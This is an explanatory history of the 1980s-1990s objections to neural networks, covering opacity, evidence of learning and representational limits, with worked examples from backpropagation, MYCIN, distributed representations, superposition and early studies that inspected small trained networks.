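# Early objections to neural networks: opacity, unproven learning and limited representational power

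## What were these networks, and what was held against them?

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A researcher supplies examples with the right answers, rather than writing out the steps of the task, and a training procedure adjusts the connection strengths until the network's answers come close to the right ones. According to MIT News' *Explained*, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the first trainable network, the perceptron, at Cornell in 1957. Larger networks with a practical training method became popular in 1986, and the movement around them was called connectionism.

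Critics of the 1980s and 1990s raised three objections to these networks. The opacity objection is that the knowledge in a network cannot be read or used from outside it. The evidence objection is that good performance does not show that a network has learned what it appears to have learned. The capacity objection is that a given kind of network cannot represent the functions or structures a task requires. Writers have often treated these as one objection, which is a mistake because answering one may not answer the others.

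### Units, weights and layers

A unit receives numbers from other units or from the outside world. It multiplies each number by the weight of the connection it came along, adds up the products, and turns the sum into a single output. A threshold unit outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. For example, a threshold unit might have two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and a weight of 1 on both connections. With a threshold of 1.5, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes it compute "or".

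Designers arrange units in layers. Input units hold the data and output units give the answer. Between them there may be hidden units, whose role is set by training rather than by the designer. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams explained in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, the 1986 chapter that did much to revive the field, that a network without hidden units sends similar inputs to similar outputs. This often helps the network handle cases it has never met, but some tasks require similar inputs to produce different outputs, or dissimilar inputs to produce the same one. The standard example is exclusive-or, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The inputs 00 and 11, which have nothing in common, must produce the same answer, while 00 and 01, which differ in one place, must produce different ones. No single threshold unit can compute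 exclusive-or, whatever its weights.

### Two networks for one task

Two hidden units are enough, and there is more than one way to use them. Here, [condition] denotes a unit that outputs 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and x and y are the inputs.

Network one has the hidden units h1 = [x + y > 0.5] and h2 = [x + y > 1.5], and it outputs [h1 − h2 > 0.5].

Network two has hidden units h1 = [x − y > 0.5] and h2 = [y − x > 0.5], and outputs [h1 + h2 > 0.5].

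| x | y | Network one: h1, h2 | Network one: output | Network two: h1, h2 | Network two: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks have identical output columns but different hidden columns. In network one, the hidden layer counts the inputs that are on, with h1 meaning "at least one input is on" and h2 meaning "both are". It doesn't record which input was on, since 01 and 10 give the same hidden pattern. Network two's hidden units mean "x without y" and "y without x", so they distinguish 01 from 10 but give the same pattern when neither input is on as when both are.

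Both networks score perfectly on the four original inputs, so the difference between them shows in their outputs only when someone damages the networks or tries other inputs. Silencing h2 (now called ablation, and lesioning in older papers) turns network one into a plain "or", which gets 11 wrong, and makes network two get 01 wrong. With both networks intact and x and y each set to 0.3, the sum in network one is 0.6, so h1 comes on, h2 stays off, and the output is 1. In network two the differences are zero, so the output is 0.

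Rumelhart and colleagues found that training produced both designs. They trained networks on the parity problem, in which the answer is 1 if an odd number of inputs are on. The hidden units came to act as counters, with the first coming on for one or more active inputs, the second for two or more, and so on. Their weights to the output were alternately positive and negative. For two inputs, that scheme is network one. They also trained networks to detect whether a string of 0s and 1s is symmetric about its middle. Training settled on two hidden units, each with weights of equal size and opposite sign on mirrored positions, so that the inputs from a symmetric string cancel to zero in both units. For strings of length two, those are the hidden units of network two, with the output inverted. The researchers had not thought of either general solution before training produced it.

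### How training sets the weights

They used backpropagation, which needs a smoother unit than the threshold kind. They usually chose the logistic, or sigmoid, unit, whose output is 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is the weighted sum plus an adjustable constant called the bias. The output rises gradually from 0 to 1 as s increases, so a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output.

Training starts from small random weights. In a forward pass, the network computes its output o for one example, which has a target t. The output unit's error signal is (t − o) × o(1 − o), where the second factor is the slope of the sigmoid. A hidden unit has no target of its own, which had been the difficulty before backpropagation. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal of each unit the hidden unit feeds by the connecting weight, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by the hidden unit's own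 slope to get its error signal. Every weight then changes by a small constant, the learning rate, times the error signal of the unit it leads to, times the output of the unit it comes from. For example, if an output unit gives 0.6 and its target is 1, its error signal is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096. If a hidden unit with output 0.5 feeds it through a weight of 2, the hidden unit's error signal is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.096 × 2 = 0.048. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight between them goes from 2 to 2.024. The procedure then repeats with the next example. Each step is a small move downhill on the total squared error, so the method is a form of gradient descent.

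In one of their runs on exclusive-or, Rumelhart and colleagues gave the network a single hidden unit plus direct connections from input to output. It solved the problem after 558 sweeps through the four patterns. The hidden unit came on only when both inputs were off, and then switched the output off. The mathematician Seymour Papert discussed this network in *One AI or Many?* (1988). He put its training at 2,232 repetitions (558 sweeps of four patterns) and wondered whether to be more impressed that it had learned at all or that it had learned "so slowly and laboriously".

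Backpropagation appealed to its inventors because of the hidden units. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) wrote that the ability to create useful new features distinguished it from earlier, simpler methods. But because no designer chose these features, no designer had named them, and other programs of the period were much better in this respect.

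### Programs that could list their reasons

The leading alternative was the expert system, a program that applies if-then rules collected from human specialists. The best-known example is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating serious bacterial infections. One of its rules, translated into English, is: if the organism is gram-negative and its shape is coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly the conclusion follows.

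Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program prints the rule it is working through: the organism is already known to be a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen, so if the patient did not catch it in hospital, it probably belongs to the enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY prints the next rule up, which uses that category to identify the organism. HOW traces a finding back to its source. When the doctor enters HOW for the oxygen finding, MYCIN cites rule 27. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

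The program did this by a simple method. Its designers built every rule from a library of 60 primitive functions, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English by filling in the blanks. It also kept a tree of its goals, recording which rules it had tried for each goal and whether they had succeeded. It answered WHY by moving up this tree and HOW by moving down it. A comparable record for a backpropagation network would be a long list of multiplications.

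Expert systems were less transparent than the demonstration suggests. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) recounts that William Clancey, who helped write MYCIN's explanation facility, questioned in 1983 whether a flat collection of if-then rules was an adequate way to encode expertise once other people had to modify the rules or teach from them. A list of rules can show which steps led to an answer without showing why anyone believes the rules. Still, a doctor could inspect the steps and dispute them, and people in the field had come to expect that much. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, the British researcher Donald Michie defined an expert system as a "knowledge-based source of advice and explanation". A neural network could supply the advice but not the explanation.

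Researchers made the same demand of programs that learn. In *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning* (1983), Ryszard Michalski, a founder of the symbolic school of machine learning, proposed a comprehensibility postulate, under which a learning program should produce symbolic descriptions like those a human expert might give after studying the same cases. Duch, Setiono and Zurada (2004) write that machine learning began with this explicit aim, but concede that such understanding is not always feasible. Advocates of the postulate also did not accept that comprehensible descriptions had to be less accurate. Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986), in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, reported a program that learned decision rules in three medical domains and matched the accuracy of human experts.

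In 1988 Michie turned the demand into a scale of three criteria, as Muggleton and colleagues describe. A learner meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also state what it has learned in symbolic form. The ultra-strong criterion also requires it to teach the result to a person, who must then do better than someone who has studied only the training data. A backpropagation network could meet the weak criterion but had no way to meet the strong one, because it held what it had learned only as numerical weights.

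### Who pressed which objection

Michie and Michalski therefore supported one version of the opacity objection, that a learning system should produce results its users can read. Marvin Minsky, Papert's colleague at MIT, made a different version, arguing that the other parts of a mind could not use knowledge stored in a network's weights.

The capacity objection is older. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved limits on what networks with a single trainable layer can compute. As Papert later illustrated, a small perceptron easily tells triangles from squares, but only a very large one can learn whether a figure is one connected object or several. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn applied the objection to thought. They argued that thoughts have parts that can be recombined, so anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary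 loves John. They called this property systematicity and argued that connectionist networks did not explain it.

The language researchers Steven Pinker and Alan Prince were mainly concerned with the evidence for learning. In 1988 they published a detailed criticism of a network that appeared to have learned the English past tense. The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer at Berkeley, were also concerned about evidence. They had spent years attacking rule-based artificial intelligence and were far more sympathetic to networks, but they doubted that a network would generalise from its examples as a person would. They also helped to spread the story of a tank detector that had learned to detect something other than tanks.

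These critics had little in common beyond their target. The Dreyfuses thought expertise could not be written down as rules, which is the opposite of what Michie hoped, and Fodor and Pylyshyn would have objected just as much to a network whose every weight was labelled. The objections are also separate in the exclusive-or example. Network one has the capacity for the task and anyone can read it, but an observer still cannot tell from its four correct answers what it will do with 0.3 and 0.3.

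### From *Perceptrons* to the late 1990s

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis that drew on interviews with people in the field, describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. Minsky and Papert's 1969 book usually gets the blame for ending the early research. Papert admitted that "some hostility" lay behind the book and that he wanted to stop money flowing into misleading applications. He also granted that it wrongly suggested that single-layer networks were the heart of the matter. But he protested that more than half of it was findings in the perceptron's favour, and that readers took it to prove far more than it did. Rumelhart and colleagues support him on one important point, noting that Minsky and Papert had themselves recognised that a large enough hidden layer can support any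 mapping from input to output, though the field lacked a reliable way to train one.

Expert systems flourished in the meantime. By 1985 David Parker and Yann Le Cun had each independently developed something close to backpropagation. The *Nature* paper and the volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which contained the longer chapter, appeared in 1986, and by January 1987 connectionism had reached the *New York Times Book Review*. Papert did not believe that better technology explained the excitement, since the celebrated demonstrations all ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". This argument rules out faster hardware as the cause, but it is much weaker against the other part of the technical explanation, the new learning rule, which nobody had used this way in 1970.

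The critics responded quickly. Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack, Pinker and Prince's attack, and Michie's criteria all appeared in 1988. Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* with a new chapter warning that the revival rested on toy problems and that no analysis showed performance would hold up on problems of realistic size.

In the 1990s the comprehensibility requirement lost ground within machine learning. Comprehensibility was harder to measure than accuracy, which was easy to measure, and Muggleton and colleagues say this is why later definitions of the field, including Tom Mitchell's, mention only predictive performance. Mitchell's textbook, Mitchell (1997), presents backpropagation as the basis of the most common and practical network methods. A few years later networks were out of favour again, and many researchers had moved to support vector machines, which had a tidier mathematical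 theory. MIT News attributes the change to the networks' indecipherable strategies. That can be only part of the reason, because the more powerful, nonlinear support vector machines don't give a doctor readable rules like MYCIN's either.

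## Why can the knowledge in a trained network not simply be read off its weights?

Anyone with access to a trained network can print its weights. For the two exclusive-or networks, the weights come close to an explanation, but those of larger networks are rarely so easy to interpret. Berkeley, in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, quotes two connectionist researchers who wrote in 1989 that anyone who looks inside a network sees only "a big pile of goo".

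### Minsky's problem of opacity

Minsky (1990) called this the Problem of Opacity and ranked it as the most serious limitation of connectionist networks. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, reprinted in *AI Magazine* in 1991, he wrote that the knowledge in a network's numerical coefficients "is not accessible outside that net".

The outsider he meant was usually another part of the same mind, rather than a doctor or an engineer. In his theory, the Society of Mind, a mind consists of many specialised agencies that use one another's abilities. Suppose one network has learned to recognise arches and another part of the system has to build one. The builder needs a description of an arch as two uprights with a block across the top. The recogniser has only weights that turn an image into a yes or a no, and nothing in them has the form of a parts list that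 the builder could use.

Minsky argued that the more a network spreads each piece of knowledge over its weights, the harder it becomes for any other system to pick out the pieces and reason about them. He thought that this would eventually hurt the network's own learning too. A learner has to work out which of its ideas contributed to a success and then improve on them, but a distributed network has no separate ideas to credit and no explicit hypotheses to revise. He concluded that such systems may work well up to a point but should start to fail on larger problems, unless some opposing mechanism pushes them towards internal simplification and localisation.

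Minsky's argument is weakest where it moves from access to learning. Backpropagation assigns credit to weights rather than ideas, and it corrects each weight even if that weight means little by itself. Minsky could have answered that small corrections will never produce a really new idea, but his argument would then depend on whether large problems need such ideas, which nobody knew in 1990.

He suspected, though, that the problem is so hard that brains never solved it either. He thought they got round it because some parts of the brain learn rough models of what other parts do, mostly by watching from outside "like miniature scientists". A perfect model of a network would be useless, since it would only duplicate the network. He also thought opacity was often an acceptable drawback, because people make many decisions by adding up evidence, and analysing each one would not be worth the effort.

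Minsky also did not think that symbols guarantee clarity. For example, given four statements A, B, C and D, every symbol in the formula "AB or AC or AD or BC or BD or CD" has a meaning, yet few readers see at once that it means "at least two of the four". Minsky rewrote it as S(2), which makes its relation to S(1) and S(3) obvious. The long formula lacks the intermediate concept of counting, and a network can lack an intermediate concept in the same way. Not every network does, since the hidden units of network one in the exclusive-or example are exactly S(1) and S(2) for two inputs.

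### Why networks spread their knowledge out

Connectionists had chosen this arrangement knowingly. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted two ways of storing concepts. In a local representation, each concept has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. They granted that the local kind is easier to understand, because the network's structure mirrors the structure of the knowledge it contains, but they argued that the distributed kind gets more out of the same number of units.

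Hinton and colleagues' main illustration is the position of a dot on a square. A local code with 100 units divides the square into a 10 by 10 grid with one unit per cell, so a dot that crosses from one side to the other passes through 10 distinguishable positions. In what they called coarse coding, each unit instead responds to a circular zone, and the zones are scattered at random and overlap. The pattern of active units changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a zone. If the radius of each zone is a tenth of the side of the square, the dot passes through about 20 zones and crosses about 40 boundaries (ignoring the edges of the square), so the code distinguishes about 40 positions. Doubling the radius doubles this to about 80. With n units, zones of radius r and features that vary along k dimensions, the accuracy is proportional to n × r^(k−1). For an edge in three-dimensional space, which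 takes six numbers to specify, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate.

The larger circles cause both the gain in capacity and the loss in legibility. A dot switches on about three units with the smaller circles and about thirteen with the larger ones. Together, the thirteen units locate the dot more precisely, although each one alone locates it less precisely. Hinton and colleagues explained this in terms of information. A unit that is on half the time carries one bit, the most an on-off unit can carry. A unit reserved for one rare item is the easiest kind to label, but it carries far less information because it is nearly always off.

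If several dots are present and some fall within the same zones, the pattern in a coarse code no longer shows which combination of dots produced it. The features must therefore be sparse, meaning that few are present at once. As a rule of thumb, the zones should be about as wide as the distance between dots that appear together.

Sharing units also makes a network generalise. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, training the network that chimpanzees like onions also makes it more likely to respond that gorillas do. But the same weights then hold facts about both animals, and Hinton and colleagues said that nobody can point to the place where a particular memory is stored.

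In one experiment, researchers trained a network to link 20 three-letter words to arbitrary meanings through a middle layer of 20 units. The layer had enough units to give each word its own, but after training, each unit served many words and each word used many units. The trained network was right 99.9% of the time. When the researchers removed one middle unit, errors typically rose slightly on several words, but no word disappeared completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of a different word. Spreading each word across many units makes the network robust to damage, but it also means that an experimenter who silences the units one at a time will not find one that holds a given word.

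### Three features in two units

A smaller example shows how a network can hold more features than it has units. Give two units the job of recording three features, and assign each feature a pair of values:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−1/2, √3/2)
- feature 3: (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each feature's two numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a page, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart. When several features are active, the units hold the sum of their arrows. To read a feature, the next layer computes a weighted sum of the units' values, using the two numbers of that feature's arrow as the weights. This is called a dot product. The layer then replaces any negative result with zero, a step called rectification.

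| Active features | Values of the two units | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (−1/2, √3/2) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (−1/2, −√3/2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | (1/2, −√3/2) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the reading is perfect. If feature 1 is on, its own dot product is 1 and the other two are −1/2, which rectification sets to zero. When two features are active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, because each arrow partly cancels the other. The pair can still be identified if features are always fully on or fully off. If features vary in strength, though, a reading of 0.5 for feature 1 might mean that it is half on and alone, or fully on alongside another feature. When all three are active, the arrows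 cancel completely, and the units look the same as when no feature is active. The scheme therefore works as long as features are seldom active together, as coarse coding also requires.

The code is hard to understand by inspecting the units one by one. The first unit takes the value 1 for feature 1 and −1/2 for both of the others. The second takes the value 0 for feature 1 and responds to features 2 and 3 with opposite signs. Neither unit's meaning can be captured in a short label, although the code as a whole is simple. Turning all three arrows by 90 degrees would leave every reading in the table unchanged but give the two units quite different responses. Two networks could therefore use effectively the same code and have weights that look nothing alike.

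Storing features in this way is now called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposed that networks can hold more features than they have units by representing them as overlapping directions in the space of activations, and that this works because most features are absent most of the time. Superposition is closely related to coarse coding, but the reason for the overlap differs. In a coarse code, two dots share units because they are near each other, so the overlap carries information, whereas in superposition unrelated features may share units simply because there are too few units.

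If the account is right, the knowledge would have readable parts, but they would be directions rather than units, and the opacity objection would become a problem of finding those directions. Researchers try to find them with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

Superposition remains a hypothesis, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, lists it among the field's core hypotheses. The survey also lists difficulties with sparse autoencoders, including features that change with the random seed and doubts about identifiability, which is whether the data pick out one correct set of features. These difficulties bear on superposition itself, because the claim that a network has more features than units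 presupposes a definite list of features to count. In the two-unit example, the list came first and the code was built to fit it, but with a real network researchers have only the activations and must infer both.

### Where a network keeps the belief that dogs have fur

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory works like a certain kind of network with distributed storage, then people do not have beliefs.

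Ramsey and colleagues started from how people ordinarily talk about beliefs. Someone can forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator and forget nothing else. A detective who knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train has stopped running may infer that the butler is lying from either fact alone or from both, and there is a fact about which of these inferences the detective made. Ordinary psychology therefore treats beliefs as separate states, each with its own content and each able to affect a person's thinking when the others do not. Ramsey and colleagues called this propositional modularity.

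They then trained a network, Network A, to judge 16 propositions such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They ran backpropagation until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalised a little, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales", neither of which was among the 16. If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, such a network has 68 weights and five biases, and many of them affect every answer. So, they argued, it makes no sense to ask whether the network's record of one proposition helped produce a given answer, because no distinct part of the network is that record.

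They trained Network B in the same way on the same propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a conventional memory model, adding a fact means adding an item, but the differences between Networks A and B were many and widespread, and no single difference represented the new fact. These differences cannot all be attributed to the added proposition, because training starts from random weights and two runs on the same 16 propositions can also end in different places. The comparison does support a related point, that countless networks could hold the information that dogs have fur without necessarily sharing any feature of their weights that sets them apart from other networks.

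Ramsey and colleagues answered the complaint that the networks are toys by saying they were defending only a conditional claim, that *if* memory is like this, there are no beliefs. Others suggested that the belief is the pattern of activation on the hidden units, which for "Dogs have fur" was 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues replied that people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, while an activation pattern lasts only as long as its input. They also thought the belief could not be a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, because all the dispositions rest on the same weights, and none can act while the rest stay idle.

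One objection was that a network might store its knowledge in a discrete but hidden encoding. A word processor, for example, may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, yet anyone who knows the system can delete that sentence and leave the rest intact. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they could not rule out such an encoding in networks and that its discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but said that the burden of proof lay with the critic.

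The two-unit example shows why the concession matters. Feature 1 has no unit to itself, yet when features occur one at a time, subtracting feature 1's arrow in proportion to its reading erases feature 1 and leaves the other two untouched. A feature can therefore be discrete without having its own unit. Because the example concerns temporary activations rather than lasting memories, it does not refute the argument, but it weakens the inference from "every weight is involved in everything" to "nothing in here is separate". Researchers have since taken on the critic's task, and the methods that Barez and colleagues survey include some for locating a piece of knowledge in a model and editing it there.

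Other replies disputed the inference from neural networks to the non-existence of beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that quantum physics does not vindicate the everyday picture of medium-sized objects either, yet nobody infers that there are no tables or chairs. The philosopher Radu Bogdan held that commonsense psychology is a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, not a theory of the mind's machinery, and that it is not committed to any particular architecture.

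The conditional is also limited to networks that their makers offer as rivals to conventional models of thought, rather than as accounts of how the brain implements those models. Hinton and colleagues had said that it would be wrong to see distributed representations as an alternative to schemes such as semantic networks, and more fruitful to see them as one way of implementing those schemes, with useful properties of its own.

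### The case that opacity is no defect

Smolensky, one of the two researchers behind the remark about goo, did offer networks as a rival account, and he did not regard their illegibility as a fault. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) distinguished cultural knowledge from intuition. Cultural knowledge, such as physics or law, has to be in words because many people must have access to it, check one another's conclusions, and pass it on to beginners. The intuition of an experienced physicist or a native speaker is not open to public inspection, is not completely reliable, and comes only from long experience. Smolensky rejected the assumption that experts unconsciously follow rules similar to those beginners follow consciously, partly because programs built on it had proved brittle and partly because experts in many fields could not put their knowledge into rules.

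His alternative was that intuition works at a "subconceptual" level, below the concepts people use to describe a task. A concept such as "go" is a pattern over many units, and the units stand for much finer features. The exact laws hold at the level of the units, so any account in terms of ordinary concepts will be incomplete, informal or approximate. On this view, we should expect a system that models intuition to have no sentences in its weights, and critics who object to this are asking for the wrong kind of description.

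Experiments can show how hard the finer features are to read, and Berkeley found them less mysterious than their reputation suggests. He and his colleagues trained a network with ten hidden units on 576 simple logical arguments and recorded how strongly each unit responded to each argument. One unit's responses fell into three separate bands, one for arguments containing "or", one for "if … then" and one for "not both … and". Most bands in the other units also had an interpretation, though often a complicated one. The method was tailored to the unusual type of unit in this network, so the result may not carry over to ordinary networks.

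The comparison with human experts is a good reply to the claim that real knowledge must be statable, but a poor one to Michie, who was complaining about machines that give advice. Smolensky himself wrote that knowledge confined to one individual has limited social value, which is why knowledge in science and law has to be written down. The same applies to a diagnostic network, since other people have to check its conclusions and act on them. Smolensky's defence therefore works for networks as models of the mind, but does not meet the demand for explanations in medicine.

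### What happened to Minsky's prediction

Minsky never said at what size distributed systems would begin to fail. He even allowed that the limit might lie beyond any scale people needed, so no result so far can strictly refute him. But his prediction was wrong about the following decades. The knowledge in networks did stay hard to extract from outside, as he expected, but the networks kept learning. Barez and colleagues describe exponential improvement in what AI systems can do, while methods of explaining their internal mechanisms have lagged behind. If opacity stopped learning, capability should have stalled along with understanding.

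A defender could point to his "unless" and argue that perhaps large networks succeed because they do simplify themselves internally. There is some evidence for this. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in 2014 found edge detectors in the early layers of an image-recognition network and detectors of increasingly complex patterns deeper in. Others soon found single units in language networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Nobody had built these features in. But if ordinary training produces this simplification on its own, opacity is no longer a reason to expect networks to fail.

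Minsky aimed his warning at homogeneous networks with as little built-in structure as possible. Today's language models are transformers, which have a built-in mechanism, attention, for moving information between the words of a text. That is more structure than the networks of 1990 had, but it is still very different from his society of specialised agencies, and its purpose is not to make the model's knowledge clear to anything else. Some researchers now train networks under pressure towards sparse weights or sparse features, which is close to the opposing mechanism he called for. Barez and colleagues class these methods as interpretability by design, because they are meant to make networks easier to read rather than to rescue large ones that have stopped learning.

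## What did researchers find when they opened small networks?

When Minsky described the problem of opacity in 1990, researchers had already been inspecting trained networks for at least four years. They chose networks small enough to draw, and several found units, or groups of units, that they could name.

### A family tree in six hidden units

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian. The trees had the same shape, with twelve people each, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. With twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew, the trees gave 104 facts. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to complete the fact. For Colin and "aunt", for example, it had to switch on the output units for both of Colin's aunts.

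Each of the 24 people and 12 relationships had its own input unit, so the inputs contained no information about which people were alike. The person units fed six hidden units, and the relationship units fed another six. Further layers of twelve and six units led to the 24 outputs. Only one person unit was on at a time, so its weight to each of the six hidden units it fed determined how that hidden unit responded to the person. Hinton could therefore see what a hidden unit did by drawing its 24 incoming weights, with white rectangles for positive weights, black ones for negative, and the English family in a row above the Italian one.

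One of the six units mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another recorded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and another recorded the branch of the family. None of these features was explicit in the facts. Most units did not record nationality, so counterparts in the two families had very similar patterns, and what the network learned about one family tended to carry over to the other. None of the six recorded sex. Each relationship word already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman), so the sex of the first person adds nothing. One of the six relationship units only predicted the sex of the answer.

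To make the weights easier to interpret, Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2% after each change, so a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error. This was a mild form of the pressure towards simplicity that Minsky later said distributed networks would need. The network reached negligible error in 573 sweeps through the examples without this "weight decay", but the weights Hinton drew came from a run of 1,500 sweeps with it. Decay can also make a network harder to read. It penalises the sum of the squared weights, and two weights of w/2 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of w, so it sometimes split one job between two similar units.

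He trained the network on 100 of the facts and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in another. Eight answers are too few to show how well it generalised, but simple association can't explain the seven correct ones, because the person in each test question had appeared in training only with other answers.

### Vowels, consonants and sonar echoes

In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) described NETtalk, a network that took seven characters of English text at a time and produced the sound of the middle letter. Each of the seven positions had 29 units for letters, punctuation and word boundaries, giving 203 inputs. These fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 outputs. The outputs represented features of the sound, such as voicing and the position of the mouth, along with stress and syllable boundaries. The version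 they analysed gave the right sound 95% of the time on 1,000 common words.

On average, a letter strongly activated about a fifth of the hidden units. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could label a few of them, including one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in more than one regularity. So they studied the layer as a whole. They calculated each hidden unit's average activity for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as "k", which gave them 79 lists of 80 numbers. They then used hierarchical clustering, which joins the two closest lists and keeps joining the closest groups until a single tree contains them all.

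The tree's main division completely separated vowels from consonants. Within the vowels, the pairings grouped by letter, while the consonants grouped more by how similar they sounded. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks trained from different random starting weights. The final weights were completely different, and no unit in one network could be matched with a unit that had the same function in another, but the three trees had the same hierarchy apart from some details. They concluded that researchers should look for what such networks have in common in groups of units rather than in single units or connections.

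They also argued that NETtalk could not have memorised the dictionary. Random changes to the weights did little harm until they averaged about 0.25, so each weight needed only about 4 bits of precision, and the whole network held about 80,000 bits. The dictionary of 20,012 words took nearly 2,000,000 bits. The argument is strong for the full dictionary, but weaker for the network whose hidden units they analysed, which had trained on only 1,000 words. At the same rate, those words would take about 100,000 bits, not much more than the network could hold. Better evidence against memorisation is that a larger network, with 120 hidden units, got 77% of the sounds right across the whole dictionary after training on the same 1,000 words.

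The engineer Paul Gorman worked with Sejnowski on a network that had to tell a metal cylinder from a rock by its sonar echo. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, a description of the data maintained by Scott Fahlman, gives the details. There were 208 echoes, each recorded as 60 numbers for the energy in different frequency bands. When Gorman and Sejnowski made sure that both the training and test halves of the data included echoes from every angle, a network with 12 hidden units classified 90.4% of the 104 test echoes correctly. Without hidden units the score was 73.1%, so the hidden layer helped. Three trained people scored between 88% and 97%, though they may have had information from the raw signal that the network lacked.

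Gorman and Sejnowski looked at the weights into the hidden units and at the echoes that activated them most. They reported that the units had become sensitive to features such as the echo's bandwidth and how it began and died away. These labels are harder to check than Hinton's, because deciding that a pattern over 60 frequency bands means "onset" takes some interpretation, while anyone can look up which generation Colin belongs to. The score also depended on how they divided the data. With random divisions, the best average on test echoes was 84.7%, apparently because some test sets contained angles that were rare in training.

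### Elman's paths through a sentence

These networks processed each input independently of earlier ones. Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist in San Diego, studied networks with a memory. In his simple recurrent network, the hidden layer receives the current word and a copy of its own activity from the previous step, so its state depends on what came before. In an experiment published in 1990, he trained such a network only to predict the next word, using 10,000 two- and three-word sentences made from 29 words. Each word had its own input unit, so the encoding did not indicate whether it was a noun or a verb.

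Elman averaged the network's hidden activity for each word over all its contexts, then clustered the averages. Verbs separated from nouns, and the nouns divided into living and nonliving things, with people separate from animals. These categories must have come from word order, because the network received no other information about the words. *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria's review of these methods, counts Elman's analysis among the cases where clustering gave sensible results.

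An average over contexts hides how the hidden state changes during a sentence, so in 1991 Elman applied principal component analysis to a network trained on sentences with relative clauses, in which a verb may have to agree with a noun several words back. The method treats each hidden state as a point in a space with one dimension per hidden unit. It finds the direction along which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of units varies together. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction.

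Elman used a few of these components to draw a sentence as a path with one point per word. One component separated sentences with singular subjects from those with plural subjects, a difference the network had to retain to predict the verb's form. Other researchers later turned the states of recurrent networks into automata with a finite list of states and transitions.

### What the diagrams leave out

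Bullinaria tried these methods on a network that he could check word by word. It was a descendant of NETtalk with 300 hidden units, trained on 2,998 one-syllable words. It pronounced all of them correctly, along with 98.8% of 166 made-up words. When he clustered the averages for each letter and sound, he got much the same tree as before, with vowels together and consonants together.

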